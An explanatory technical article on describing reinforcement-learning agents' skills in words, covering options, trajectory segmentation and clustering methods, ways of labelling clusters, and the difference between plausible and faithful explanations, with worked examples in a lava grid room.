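# Describing an AI agent's learned skills in words, and whether the descriptions explain its decisions

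## What a learned skill is and what its description claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The trained agent is usually a neural network, and it is hard to tell from its many internal numbers why it acts as it does. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain this behaviour, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 of its papers. Some researchers in the field describe a trained agent by its skills, which are recurring patterns of behaviour longer than one action and shorter than a whole task. They give each skill a short label in ordinary words.

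### An agent in a grid room

*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small test environment for such descriptions, a grid room with lava and two goals. In a simplified version, the room is seven squares by seven, and a row of lava with a single gap runs across the middle. The agent starts above the lava, and there is a goal in each bottom corner.

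At each time step, the agent observes the state (the room's layout and its own position) and takes one of four actions: a move up, down, left or right. The run ends when the agent enters lava or reaches either goal. Reaching a goal earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. On the square just above the gap, a trained policy might give "down" a probability of 0.97.

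Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal contributes 0.9⁵, about 0.59, if the agent gets there on the sixth step, but only about 0.39 on the tenth, so training favors shorter routes. The agent gets no reward for crossing the lava itself and learns to cross it because the reward is on the other side.

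A trajectory is the record of one run (state, action, reward, next state and so on), and a segment is a continuous stretch of a trajectory, such as the five steps around the gap.

### Skills as options

Researchers have mostly used "skill" informally, as Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues note in *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of agents that learn and decide on several timescales. The most widely adopted exact definition is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh define in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999) as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. The policy π selects actions while the option runs. The termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. In their example of opening a door, the option is available where there is a door, its policy is to reach for, grasp and turn the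 knob, and the option ends once the door is open.

For a lava-crossing option in the grid room, I is the set of squares above the lava, plus the gap. π moves the agent to the gap and then down. β is 0 on the squares in I and 1 on every square below the lava. To run the option, the agent draws an action from π, moves, and stops with the probability β assigns to the new square. If it doesn't stop, it draws another action. When the option ends, a higher-level policy selects the next one. A single action counts as an option that always lasts one step. Because β depends only on the current state, the option cannot be set to end after twenty failed attempts, so Sutton and colleagues also allow π and β to depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

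Options were meant to speed up an agent's planning and learning, not to explain its decisions. In a gridworld of four rooms, Sutton and colleagues supplied eight options that led to the hallways between rooms. Planning with single actions spread accurate value estimates outward from the goal by one cell per round of computation, but with the hallway options every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. When the goal was in the middle of a room, however, the hallway options alone could never reach it. A list of skill labels has the same weakness if every labeled skill ends at a doorway, because no label then covers what the agent does inside the room.

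### Built-in skills and skills found afterwards

Two options can prescribe different actions in the same state. Sutton and colleagues give the example of picking up an object and putting it down, where the right movement at some halfway position depends on which of the two the agent is doing. In an agent built from options, the choice of action therefore depends partly on which option is running. An engineer can log which option was running when the agent stepped down, but the log doesn't show whether "crossing the lava" is a good English name for what that option learned to do.

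Many agents have no such log, because a single network maps states directly to actions. Rishav and colleagues used an algorithm to cluster similar stretches of behaviour in recorded trajectories from partly trained agents. The clusters for the lava room have labels such as "Crossing lava", "Approaching/landing on goals" and "Stuck at obstacle/wall". Each cluster is a set of examples, with no initiation set, policy or termination condition of its own. An analyst can estimate all three from the examples, but the result is a model of the recorded behaviour, not a component of the agent.

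The line between the two cases is not always clear. Klissarov and colleagues describe intermediate designs in which one network receives a goal as an extra input, and they accept that a single network may encode options implicitly in its parameters. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) gives evidence of this in models that generate a sequence one element at a time. Reinforcing an internal controller let these models learn from rare rewards where standard training on single outputs failed. A network without labelled modules may therefore contain something like skills, but clusters in its trajectories cannot show that it does, because a clustering algorithm will group similar behaviour whatever produced it.

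### Why describe behaviour at this level

Saulières sorts explanations by whether they target a single action, a particular sequence of actions, or the whole policy. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why the agent stepped down on a particular square, while a global explanation summarizes the policy, for example by describing how the agent deals with lava. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, pooled three surveys of the field and counted 192 papers on explaining policies, 105 on explaining single actions and only 11 on explaining trajectories. They argue that recurring behaviour is a missing level between the single action and the policy.

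Their clearest case is a music recommender that works well except that it answers 10% of queries with the same song. The song itself is fine, so no single recommendation needs explaining, and the fault appears only in the pattern across queries. Explanations that point to whole runs have the opposite problem of covering too much, which led Rishav and colleagues to look for smaller units. One run in the grid room may include wandering, bumping into a wall, crossing the lava and approaching a goal, so a reader who learns that a decision resembles that run does not know which of these is meant. Skills are also easier to understand than low-level actions. Klissarov and colleagues contrast the forces at a robot's joints, which hardly anyone can interpret, with a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor".

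The same skill label can succeed as a global explanation and fail as a local one, or the reverse. For example, "crossing lava" may describe a cluster well as a whole but misdescribe one step in it, where the agent was wandering aimlessly near the gap. Rachum and colleagues consider it an open empirical question whether descriptions at this level improve anyone's understanding of an agent.

### Five claims in one sentence

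A reader can take at least five different claims from a segment description such as "The agent is crossing the lava to reach the goal."

| Claim about | In the grid room | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The agent went from above the lava, through the gap, to below it | Recorded positions that differ |
| What will happen next | From similar squares the agent will pass the gap and go on to a goal | New runs in which it turns back |
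| What the agent aims at | The agent would head for a goal square wherever it lay | Runs with the goals moved, in which it still heads for the old corner |
| What caused this action | The agent stepped down because a goal lay beyond the gap | The same step after someone removes the goals |
| What the network computes | The network represents the goal or the route and uses it to choose | The same choice after someone alters that representation |

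The trajectory shows what happened, though people may disagree about where a crossing begins. A prediction concerns a tendency, so testing it takes more than one run. Rachum and colleagues start from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's analysis of behaviour as a disposition to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, and they define a behaviour measure as any function m that assigns a number to a policy. For lava crossing, the measure could be the average of π(down | s) over a chosen set of states in which the agent stands just above the gap. A value near 1 means that the agent nearly always goes through. The choice of states matters because, if the room had a second gap, an agent that always used that one could score close to 0 while crossing on every run. The measure also covers only the step into the gap, so testing the prediction that the agent will go on to a goal takes new runs.

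Descriptions of an agent's aim have often been wrong. The agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) learned to play CoinRun, a platform game, on levels where the coin always lay at the far end. They reached it competently, but when the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, they often missed it and ran to the end of the level anyway. "Going for the coin" was an accurate summary of the training runs and a good predictor of similar runs, but it was wrong about the agents' aim. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that a modest change in training fixed the problem. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level followed it wherever it was.

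Moving the goal is therefore the natural test, but it does not always reveal a single aim. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network trained on mazes with cheese near the top-right corner. When the cheese was moved, the network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues placed a useless key in a grid that a language model had to navigate. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

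An agent may also miss a goal through incompetence, so the test has to measure ability separately. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures how long an agent takes to reach any goal object in a small maze. A trained agent takes about 4 steps, while one that moves at random takes 96. The gap is large enough that incompetence is very unlikely to explain a trained agent's choice between two objects.

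Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such test can be objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can always add a further condition to the goal. In the grid room, "the goal" could likewise mean the nearer goal square, the right-hand one, or just the bottom row. The objection holds for fine distinctions, since several descriptions may fit the results of every test that anyone has run. It does not undermine the coarser result that an agent is not heading for the goal in runs where it keeps heading for an empty corner while the goal is elsewhere.

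A causal claim concerns a single action, which the agent's general aim may not explain. An agent that usually seeks goals might have taken this particular step out of a habit of following walls. Rachum and colleagues stress that a good causal explanation shows why one thing happened rather than another. The position of the gap may explain why the agent stepped down rather than right, while the goals may explain why it crossed at all rather than staying above the lava. The test is to change one feature of the state and leave the rest alone. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) draws on the psychological distinction between dispositional causes, such as a person's motives and beliefs, and situational ones outside the person's control. A single step can have both kinds of cause, which ordinary wording tends to blur. "To reach the goal" locates the cause in the agent, while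 "because lava blocked the direct way" locates it in the room.

Evidence about a network's computation has to come from inside the network. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small models that read information off a network's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it does not by itself show that the network uses it. Testing that requires altering the representation and watching the behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such a test on an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. The experimenters used directions found by probes to change the agent's internal state so that it would form and carry out worse plans. The results gave evidence that the agent's internal plans influence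 what it does.

### Plausible and faithful descriptions

A reader who sees only the finished sentence cannot tell which of these claims is supported by evidence. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that much of the literature conflates. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A text generator that has learned from human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but these may not be faithful. They argue that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on a program's explanation of why a defendant is likely to reoffend.

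People's ratings can't establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Nor is an explanation necessarily faithful because it helps users perform better. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

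Plausible explanations can still be faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured plausibility and faithfulness separately in language models' explanations and found a positive correlation, but warned that the sample was small. Even a firm correlation would give a reader little help in checking a single explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

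A skill description can be true of what the agent does without being true of how it decides, so the word "faithful" needs a qualifier. Two agents could take the same actions in every run of the grid room even though one has a lava-crossing module and the other is a single network with no corresponding part. "The agent repeatedly crosses the lava through the gap" would be faithful to the behaviour of both, but "The agent switched to its lava-crossing routine" would be faithful only to the modular agent's decision process, and no trajectory would reveal the difference. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that models which make the same predictions also reason in the same way, an assumption that rules out such pairs. Researchers often score a surrogate model, a simpler imitation of the agent, by how often it reproduces the agent's decisions. Anyone who reads that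 score as evidence about reasoning is making the same assumption.

They also doubt that an explanation can be strictly faithful. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model does. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and over which range of inputs. By that standard, "crossing lava" might describe the agent's steps well next to the gap but poorly three squares away, where the same moves could just as easily be wandering.

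## Cutting behaviour into segments and grouping them

An algorithm must sort the agent's steps into groups, including the doubtful steps three squares from the gap, before anyone can describe a group as "crossing lava". Rishav and colleagues cut and group trajectories in a single procedure that uses the recorded states and actions but not the rewards. The version they published in September 2025 covers four environments. An earlier draft, which contains the formulas and settings, covers three: the grid room, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, and Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine.

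### From steps to codes

The procedure takes sequences of state-action pairs, at most 50 steps long in the grid room. An encoder, a transformer network like those behind language models, turns each step t into a vector z_t of 128 numbers. The encoder uses only the steps up to t, so z_t reflects how the agent got there but not what it does next.

The second stage replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of vectors c₁, …, c_N that training adjusts along with the network:

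q(z_t) = the c_i with the smallest ‖z_t − c_i‖²

For example, with vectors of two numbers, z = (0.9, 0.2) lies at a squared distance of 0.05 from the entry (1, 0) and 1.45 from the entry (0, 1), so it becomes (1, 0), which is the step's code. Many slightly different steps get the same code, so the differences between them are lost.

A decoder then receives the codes and predicts the states that follow. Training minimizes a loss with two parts, weighted by a constant α:

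L = L_recon + α L_vq

L_recon = E[ Σ ‖s_t − ŝ_t‖² ]

L_vq = E[ ‖z_t − sg(c_q)‖² ] + E[ ‖sg(z_t) − c_q‖² ]

L_recon is the error in the predicted states ŝ_t. In L_vq, c_q is the chosen entry, and sg ("stop gradient") means training treats the enclosed quantity as fixed. The first term therefore moves the encoder's output towards the code, and the second moves the code towards the output, although both equal 0.05 in the example. Because the decoder has to predict states, the codes tend to keep information that helps predict where the agent will be.

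Codes on their own make poor skills because z_t depends on the steps before it, so a small variation in the approach to the gap can give the same crossing a different code. Rishav and colleagues added a clustering stage partly for this reason. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024) reports a similar problem in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. It studied agents that learn a model of their environment, and found that the codes in their codebooks were inconsistent and not guaranteed to be unique.

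### From codes to clusters

The clustering stage starts by building a graph with one node per code. In the draft, the edge from code i to code j has the weight

w_ij = Count(c_i → c_j) + λ ‖c_i − c_j‖²

where Count is the normalized frequency with which j follows i in the data, and λ sets the importance of distance. A behaviour usually lasts several steps, so codes that often follow one another probably belong together. Counts alone can mislead, though. They may split one behaviour over minor variations, or merge two different behaviours because one regularly leads to the other. The distance term is meant to correct for this by taking resemblance into account.

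The procedure adds the two directions to get a similarity S_ij = w_ij + w_ji and forms the Laplacian matrix L = D − S, where D is a diagonal matrix holding each node's total similarity to the others. (This L is unrelated to the loss.) If each code i has a number x_i, then

xᵀLx = Σ S_ij (x_i − x_j)², summed over all pairs

This sum is small when strongly connected codes have nearly equal numbers. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues are the assignments that make the sum smallest, apart from the useless assignment that gives every code the same number. Spectral clustering uses these eigenvectors as coordinates and applies k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.

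The number of clusters, k, comes from the eigenvalues. A graph with k completely separate pieces would have exactly k eigenvalues equal to zero. The procedure therefore lists the eigenvalues in ascending order, finds the largest gap between neighbours, and sets k to the number of eigenvalues below the gap.

Each step of a trajectory belongs to the cluster of its code, and an unbroken run of steps in one cluster forms a segment. A segment therefore ends wherever the cluster changes. Segments have no minimum length, so a single step in a different cluster can split a crossing into two segments with a one-step segment between them.

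In the grid room, the draft starts from 16 codes and ends with 12 clusters, so at least eight of those clusters must consist of a single code. The graph merged very little, and most of the groups a reader sees came straight from the codebook. Any inconsistency in the codes therefore carries over into the clusters.

### Four codes grouped three ways

A small invented example shows how much depends on the edge weights. Suppose the codebook for a grid room has four entries:

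- A: a step up or down in the open
- B: a step sideways in the open
- C: a step up or down beside a wall
- D: a step sideways beside a wall

The recorded runs contain 100 changes from one code to another. Forty are between A and B, in either order, and 40 are between C and D. Eight are between A and C, eight between B and D, two between A and D, and two between B and C. The codes lie at the corners of a rectangle. The squared distance is 1 between codes that share a direction, 4 between codes that share a place, and 5 between codes that share neither.

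The table gives the similarity S for each kind of pair and the best division into two groups. S adds both directions, so it includes the distance term twice.

| Edge weight | Same place (A–B, C–D) | Same direction (A–C, B–D) | Neither (A–D, B–C) | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 | A, B and C, D |
| Counts + 0.4 × squared distance | 3.60 | 0.88 | 4.02 | A, D and B, C |
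| Counts + 0.4 ÷ squared distance | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.18 | A, C and B, D |

With counts only, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.20, 0.84 and 0.96. The largest gap comes after the second eigenvalue, so k = 2. The two groups are easy to name as roaming in the open and following walls.

The second row uses the draft's formula with the draft's value of λ for the grid room, and it groups the least similar codes. According to the draft, the distance term groups behaviours with similar representations, but adding squared distance gives the most dissimilar codes the heaviest edges. The error may be only in the printed formula, since the published version or the code could calculate the weight differently. If the code did use the formula as printed, the distance term worked against its stated purpose.

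One way to reward resemblance is to divide by squared distance, as in the third row. The groups in that row are vertical and sideways movement, which are as easy to name as the first pair. Under this rule, raising λ from 0.20 to 0.22 switches the grouping from place to direction. In both lower rows, the largest eigenvalue gap comes directly after the zero eigenvalue, so the gap rule would leave all four codes in one group. Changing λ can therefore alter the number of clusters as well as their contents.

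### Cuts proposed by a language model

Other methods look for the boundaries first. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to do this with a language model, starts from the number of ways to segment a trajectory. A trajectory of T actions has T − 1 places to cut, and so 2^(T−1) possible segmentations. One of the paper's examples, a 44-action run in a simulated house, has almost nine trillion.

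The language model was given the task's goal and the list of actions in words, and asked to divide the list into pieces of at most five actions, each with a short label. In the example, the goal was to put a microwaved slice of apple on a black table, and the model might divide the 44 actions into 13 pieces, one labelled "Navigate to kitchen step 1". A second stage could merge neighbouring pieces by removing the cuts between them, but it could not add cuts. Thirteen pieces have 12 cuts between them, and each can be kept or removed, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible results.

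The second stage trains a network to reconstruct the actions from a sequence of skills. Earlier methods of this type often failed because they treated every action as its own skill, which doesn't help with a new task, or treated the whole trajectory as one skill, which reproduces the training runs perfectly but doesn't work for other tasks. Fu and colleagues added an objective based on minimum description length, which favours the skills that give the shortest description of the data.

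For example, suppose 20 grid-room runs contain the same five-step crossing, and that writing down an action or referring to a stored skill takes one unit. Storing the crossing once and referring to it 20 times takes 25 units, compared with 100 for spelling it out every time. A complete 15-step run that occurs only once takes 15 units to spell out and 16 to store and refer to once, so it isn't worth storing. The paper's objective uses a network's probabilities instead of a simple count.

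Allowing only merges keeps the search manageable, but a boundary that the language model misses cannot be recovered. The model also proposed the cuts from only a goal and a list of actions, without images, so it may well divide a run according to the usual steps for the task. This matters less for the expert demonstrations that Fu and colleagues used than for the half-trained agents in the grid room, which wander instead of following those steps.

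### Cuts from images and a grammar of skills

Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, use neither language nor actions. Their method works from image features alone, so it could in principle learn from ordinary video. It matches each of the n frames in a run to one of K skill prototypes by minimizing

⟨C, Γ⟩ + α R_temp(Γ) + λ KL(Γᵀ1 ‖ q)

Γ holds the strength of each frame's assignment to each skill, and C holds the dissimilarity between them, so the first term favors frames that look like their prototype. R_temp penalizes different labels on frames close together in time. The last term compares the overall use of the skills with a target q, typically equal use of all K, but only as a soft constraint, because some skills take up far more time than others. Each frame finally gets the skill with its strongest assignment. (This λ is not the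 one in the graph of codes.)

Two frames count as "close together in time" if they are within nr frames of each other, where n is the number of frames in the run and r is the radius. In a run of 500 frames, a radius of 0.02 would cover 10 frames on either side. The radius keeps labels from flickering, but it also makes brief behaviour, such as the two or three steps through a gap in lava, harder to label separately.

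The method then shortens each segment to one symbol, which discards its duration. It looks for repeated sequences with Sequitur, a compression algorithm from 1997. Sequitur replaces any pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs twice with a new symbol, and removes any new symbol used only once. The sequence "wood, workbench, stone, wood, workbench, pickaxe" becomes "X, stone, X, pickaxe", where X stands for "wood, workbench". New symbols can contain other new symbols, so the result is a tree with single skills at the bottom and the whole run at the top. Markers between runs stop the algorithm from joining the end of one to the start of the next.

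A sequence needs to occur only twice anywhere in the data to become a rule in this grammar. One of the test tasks in Craftax, another simplified Minecraft-like game, requires the agent to collect wood twice and stone twice in any order. Across 500 such runs, some sequences are bound to recur, and the grammar will turn them into subroutines even though their order doesn't matter. Repetition is good evidence of a skill when the sequence is long or the agent could easily have acted differently, but weak evidence when the sequence is only a pair of common symbols.

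Harvey and colleagues report more accurate segments and more coherent hierarchies overall than two earlier methods, even though those methods were also given the actions and the true order of subtasks. The reference labels came from rules that track events such as a change in the player's inventory, and Harvey and colleagues do not present them as universal truths. They labelled the same Minecraft runs twice, once with 44 skills and once with 14. A segmentation that separates two closely related actions may match the first set of labels but count as a mistake under the second.

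### Cuts where the next action is surprising

A boundary can also be a moment when behaviour becomes hard to predict. This idea comes from a theory of how people divide experience into events. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to recordings of Minecraft in *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations*. They used a network trained to predict a player's next action from the preceding frames. Its loss at each step is −log P(a_t | o₁, …, o_t), which is large when the network gave the actual action a low probability.

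The algorithm averages the losses since the last cut, including the current one, and makes a new cut when the current loss exceeds that average by more than a threshold. If the threshold is 3 and the losses are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the average is 2, and the fifth step becomes a boundary because its loss exceeds the average by 4. The algorithm then clears its memory and starts again from there. For the Minecraft data, Deng and colleagues set the threshold to 18 after considering the average length and the meaning of the resulting segments.

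They also prove that the method works under three assumptions: switches between skills are rare, the agent is confident in its actions while a skill lasts, and the first action after a switch would have been unlikely under the old skill. The theorem concerns the ratio of the new action's probability to the geometric mean of the probabilities so far. Suppose a switch has less than a 1% chance at any step, the agent nearly always takes actions with probability above 0.5, and the first action after a switch is, under the old skill, less than a twentieth as probable as usual. The ratio then very probably stays above 0.49 when the skill continues and falls below 0.08 when it changes, so a threshold can separate the two cases.

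The third assumption fails when players craft items, because their mouse movements don't change abruptly. Deng and colleagues therefore add cuts from the game's event logs when those logs are available.

The first assumption is a bigger obstacle to explaining a trained agent. It requires a switch to be improbable at every step, even given everything observed so far. This is reasonable for a human player, who may or may not go after a passing sheep. But a well-trained agent in the grid room may step into the gap every time the agent reaches it. A network trained on many of the agent's runs would learn to predict that step too, so the loss would not rise at the start of the crossing. This method will therefore find fewer boundaries when an agent behaves more regularly.

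Deng and colleagues used the segments to retrain two Minecraft agents that had learned from arbitrary cuts, one from pieces of 128 frames and the other from pieces of random length between 15 and 200 frames. Success on short tasks rose by an average of 63.7% and 52.1% relative to the original versions, although the first agent's success on one task fell from 97% to 88%. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that finds rough segments with a codebook and weak task labels, refines their boundaries, and turns them into options with learned termination conditions. The new agent could combine these skills to solve a task it had not seen. These results show that the segments are useful for building an agent, but the agent that produced the recordings may have been organized quite differently.

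### What the analyst chooses

Every one of these methods needs settings that the trajectories don't supply.

| Method | Material for the cuts | Control over length | Control over the number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishav and colleagues | States and actions | Input sequences of at most 50 or 60 steps, no minimum for a segment | 16 or 128 codes, λ and the eigenvalue gap |
| Fu and colleagues | The goal and actions in words, with observations added for merging | First pieces of at most five actions | Description-length objective |
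| Harvey and colleagues | Image features | Radius r | Maximum number of skills, K |
| Deng and colleagues | Video frames and actions, sometimes game events | Loss threshold, minimum and maximum length | None, as the algorithm only finds boundaries |

The choice of features determines which steps can count as similar. For Craftax, Harvey and colleagues compressed the raw pixels into 650 numbers that kept about 99% of the variation in the images. For Minecraft, they used MineCLIP, a network trained to match game videos with text. Steps with similar MineCLIP features may be ones that players describe in similar words. The method needs no labels, but its features may already contain some of the categories people use.

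Wang, Du and Hu (2026), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group whole trajectories by the policy that probably produced them, rather than by similar behaviour. One of their algorithms trains an imitation policy for each group, moves every trajectory to the group whose policy is most likely to generate it, and repeats. Given runs from two agents in the grid room, this method would aim to separate the agents, keeping each one's wandering together with its crossings. A skill-based method would instead try to group both agents' wandering together and separate it from their crossings.

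Methods don't even have to assign each step to a single group. *Learning Task-Agnostic Skill Bases to Uncover Motor Primitives in Animal Behavior* (2025) treats behaviour as a flexible combination of low-level movement patterns. Face grooming and body grooming, for example, share some of these patterns and differ in others. An agent that edges along a wall while approaching the gap might likewise be doing two things at once, and a method that gives each step a single label would record only one of them.

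The number of codes is also a choice. Rishav and colleagues tried codebooks of 16, 32, 64 and 128 entries in the grid room. All four predicted the states about equally well, but the larger codebooks left more of their entries unused, so the researchers settled on 16.

They chose λ by a different standard. They say in the draft that they varied it to get clusters people could interpret, and that other values might also yield clusters with some form of behaviour in them. They kept 0.7 for HalfCheetah, 0.6 for Seaquest and 0.4 for the grid room, where that value gave the largest number of clusters and the most distinct ones. This is a sensible way to produce a readable summary, but it weakens one argument for the result. If an analyst tries several settings and keeps the one whose groups are easiest to name, the groups are easy to name partly because of that selection, so their being easy to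 name is little evidence of how the agent is organized.

The draft also plots the number of clusters in the grid room against λ. Two settings can produce the same number of clusters without grouping the same steps. In the example with four codes, for instance, two groups could mean either places or directions. A better check would compare which steps each cluster contains across settings. If a lava-crossing cluster kept nearly the same steps over a wide range of λ, it would depend much less on the choice of 0.4.

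## Putting a group of segments into words

Each cluster is a numbered set of segments, and a person or a program has to write a label for it, such as "crossing lava". The table shows four ways to label an invented cluster from the grid room. Most of the cluster's segments run along the lava to the gap and then down through it.

| Method | Material | Possible label | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
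| A person looks at examples | Pictures of the segments | "Crossing lava" | Several clusters get the same name |
| A program fills in a template | A fixed list of facts that it can check | "Above the lava or in the gap, and moving down or sideways" | The label allows almost anything |
| A program searches for a logical formula | Facts over time, compared with a random agent | "At some point the agent is beside the gap, and then it moves down" | The formula also fits other clusters |
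| A language model writes a summary | A log of the steps in words | "The agent carefully looks for a safe route through the lava" | Nothing in the log supports "carefully" |

### Names chosen by eye

Rishav and colleagues name every cluster in their draft, but they don't report how many segments they looked at or whether a second person would have chosen the same names. Some of the names are easy to check, such as "Moving left" and "Filling oxygen" in Seaquest, the submarine game. But three of the ten Seaquest clusters share the name "Exploration Variety". In the grid room, two of the twelve clusters are called "Transition stage" and five others have names that mention exploration.

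The draft attributes the repeated exploration clusters to the data, which came from half-trained agents that still explored a lot. This explains why exploration fills so much of the recordings, but not why the algorithm divided it into several groups. The groups may differ in a way that nobody noticed, or the algorithm may have split them by small differences between codes that mean nothing to a person. A reader who sees the label "Exploration Variety" can't tell which of the three clusters a decision belongs to.

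A cluster can also have a clear name when its meaning is uncertain. Rishav and colleagues name cluster 5 in the grid room "Stuck at obstacle/wall", but in their discussion of limitations they cite it as an example of a cluster whose meaning is hard to verify visually. For the running robot, they label cluster 1 "Running on hind legs" in the table but describe it as running on the front legs in a figure caption. This is probably a slip, but a second person naming the clusters independently might have caught it.

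When each segment is labeled with its true skill, a researcher can report how well a cluster's name fits. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) lists the most common true skill in each cluster and the cluster's purity, which is the share of its segments that belong to that skill. A cluster with a purity of 0.6 would still get a one-word name, but the reader would know that 40% of its segments belong to other skills. Recordings of a trained agent rarely have these labels.

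### Templates filled with checkable facts

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, restrict the vocabulary in advance. Their system, CAPS, groups single states instead of segments. A user supplies short statements, called predicates, that a program can check in any state. For Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, five predicates describe position ("At the bottom") and five describe velocity ("Moving left slowly"). The user also sorts the predicates into groups whose members can't be true together.

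CAPS then labels each cluster in three steps:

1. It checks every predicate in every state of the cluster and keeps those that hold in more than a share β of the states.
2. It joins kept predicates from the same exclusive group with "or".
3. For any other pair, it computes the Pearson correlation, which measures how far the two predicates tend to hold in the same states. It joins strongly correlated pairs with "and" and the rest with "or".

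One published label describes a cluster from Cartpole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. According to the label, the pole is standing up, the "cart is either moving left or right", and the cart is on the left or in the middle. The part about movement rules out little more than a stationary cart. An earlier method by Hayes and colleagues, which kept only predicates that hold in every state, produced no label for this cluster.

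A label this loose may still be accurate. If the cluster mixes carts moving in both directions, a more specific label would be wrong, and the repeated "or"s are a sign that the states have little in common. A person naming the same cluster by eye could write "balancing", which would hide this from the reader.

The choice between "and" and "or" is less reliable. Suppose a grid-room cluster contains ten states. "Beside the lava" holds in nine of them and "moving down" also holds in nine, but the exceptions are two different states. Both predicates hold in eight states out of ten, yet their correlation is

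(0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9) / 0.09 ≈ −0.11

so the label becomes "beside the lava or moving down", which badly undersells the cluster. The reverse can happen too. If two predicates hold together in the same four states and nowhere else, their correlation is 1. With β below 0.4, CAPS would join them with "and", and the resulting label would be false of six states.

*CODEX* (Mathes, Inman and colleagues, 2023) uses templates earlier in the process. Its program writes captions for each step of an episode, such as "The door is open", and a language model turns the captions into vectors. The program clusters these vectors and picks an existing caption to represent each cluster, so the label can't contain invented text. One episode in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, produced 145 captions, which the program grouped into nine clusters and reduced to an 11-line summary. The summary included "The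 player reached the goal", surely the most important event, only because an extra rule adds captions that are sufficiently unlike the one chosen to represent the cluster.

Clustering captions also makes the groups depend on wording. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the captions included step numbers, so one soldier's approach to a target early in the game was placed in a different cluster from the same soldier's approach to the same target later on. Mathes and colleagues count this as a strength because the summary then covers both halves of the game, but for someone looking for skills, it splits one behaviour into two groups.

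### Formulas that separate an agent from random play

CAPS labels describe a set of moments and leave out their order. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, used temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. Their agents commanded an army in StarCraft II and had to destroy an enemy command center. The researchers described each time step with 51 hand-made features, clustered whole runs, and searched for formulas of two shapes:

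F(condition AND X(G[0, d; r](action)))

F(U[1, 1000; r](action AND NOT(goal), goal))

F means "at some point", X "at the next step" and U "until". G[0, d; r] means "for at least a share r of the steps from 0 to d". So the first formula describes an agent that meets a condition and then keeps up an action for a while, and the second describes one that keeps up an action until it reaches a goal. The share r allows for exceptions, since an agent that does something 95% of the time would fail a formula that requires it at every step.

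Many formulas are true of nearly every run simply because much of the map never changes. Sequeira and colleagues therefore compare the share p of a cluster's runs that satisfy a formula with the share q among runs of an agent that acts at random. If p is at least as large as q, the score is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A formula scores ln 2, about 0.69, if it holds in all the cluster's runs and half the random ones, and 0 if it holds equally often in both.

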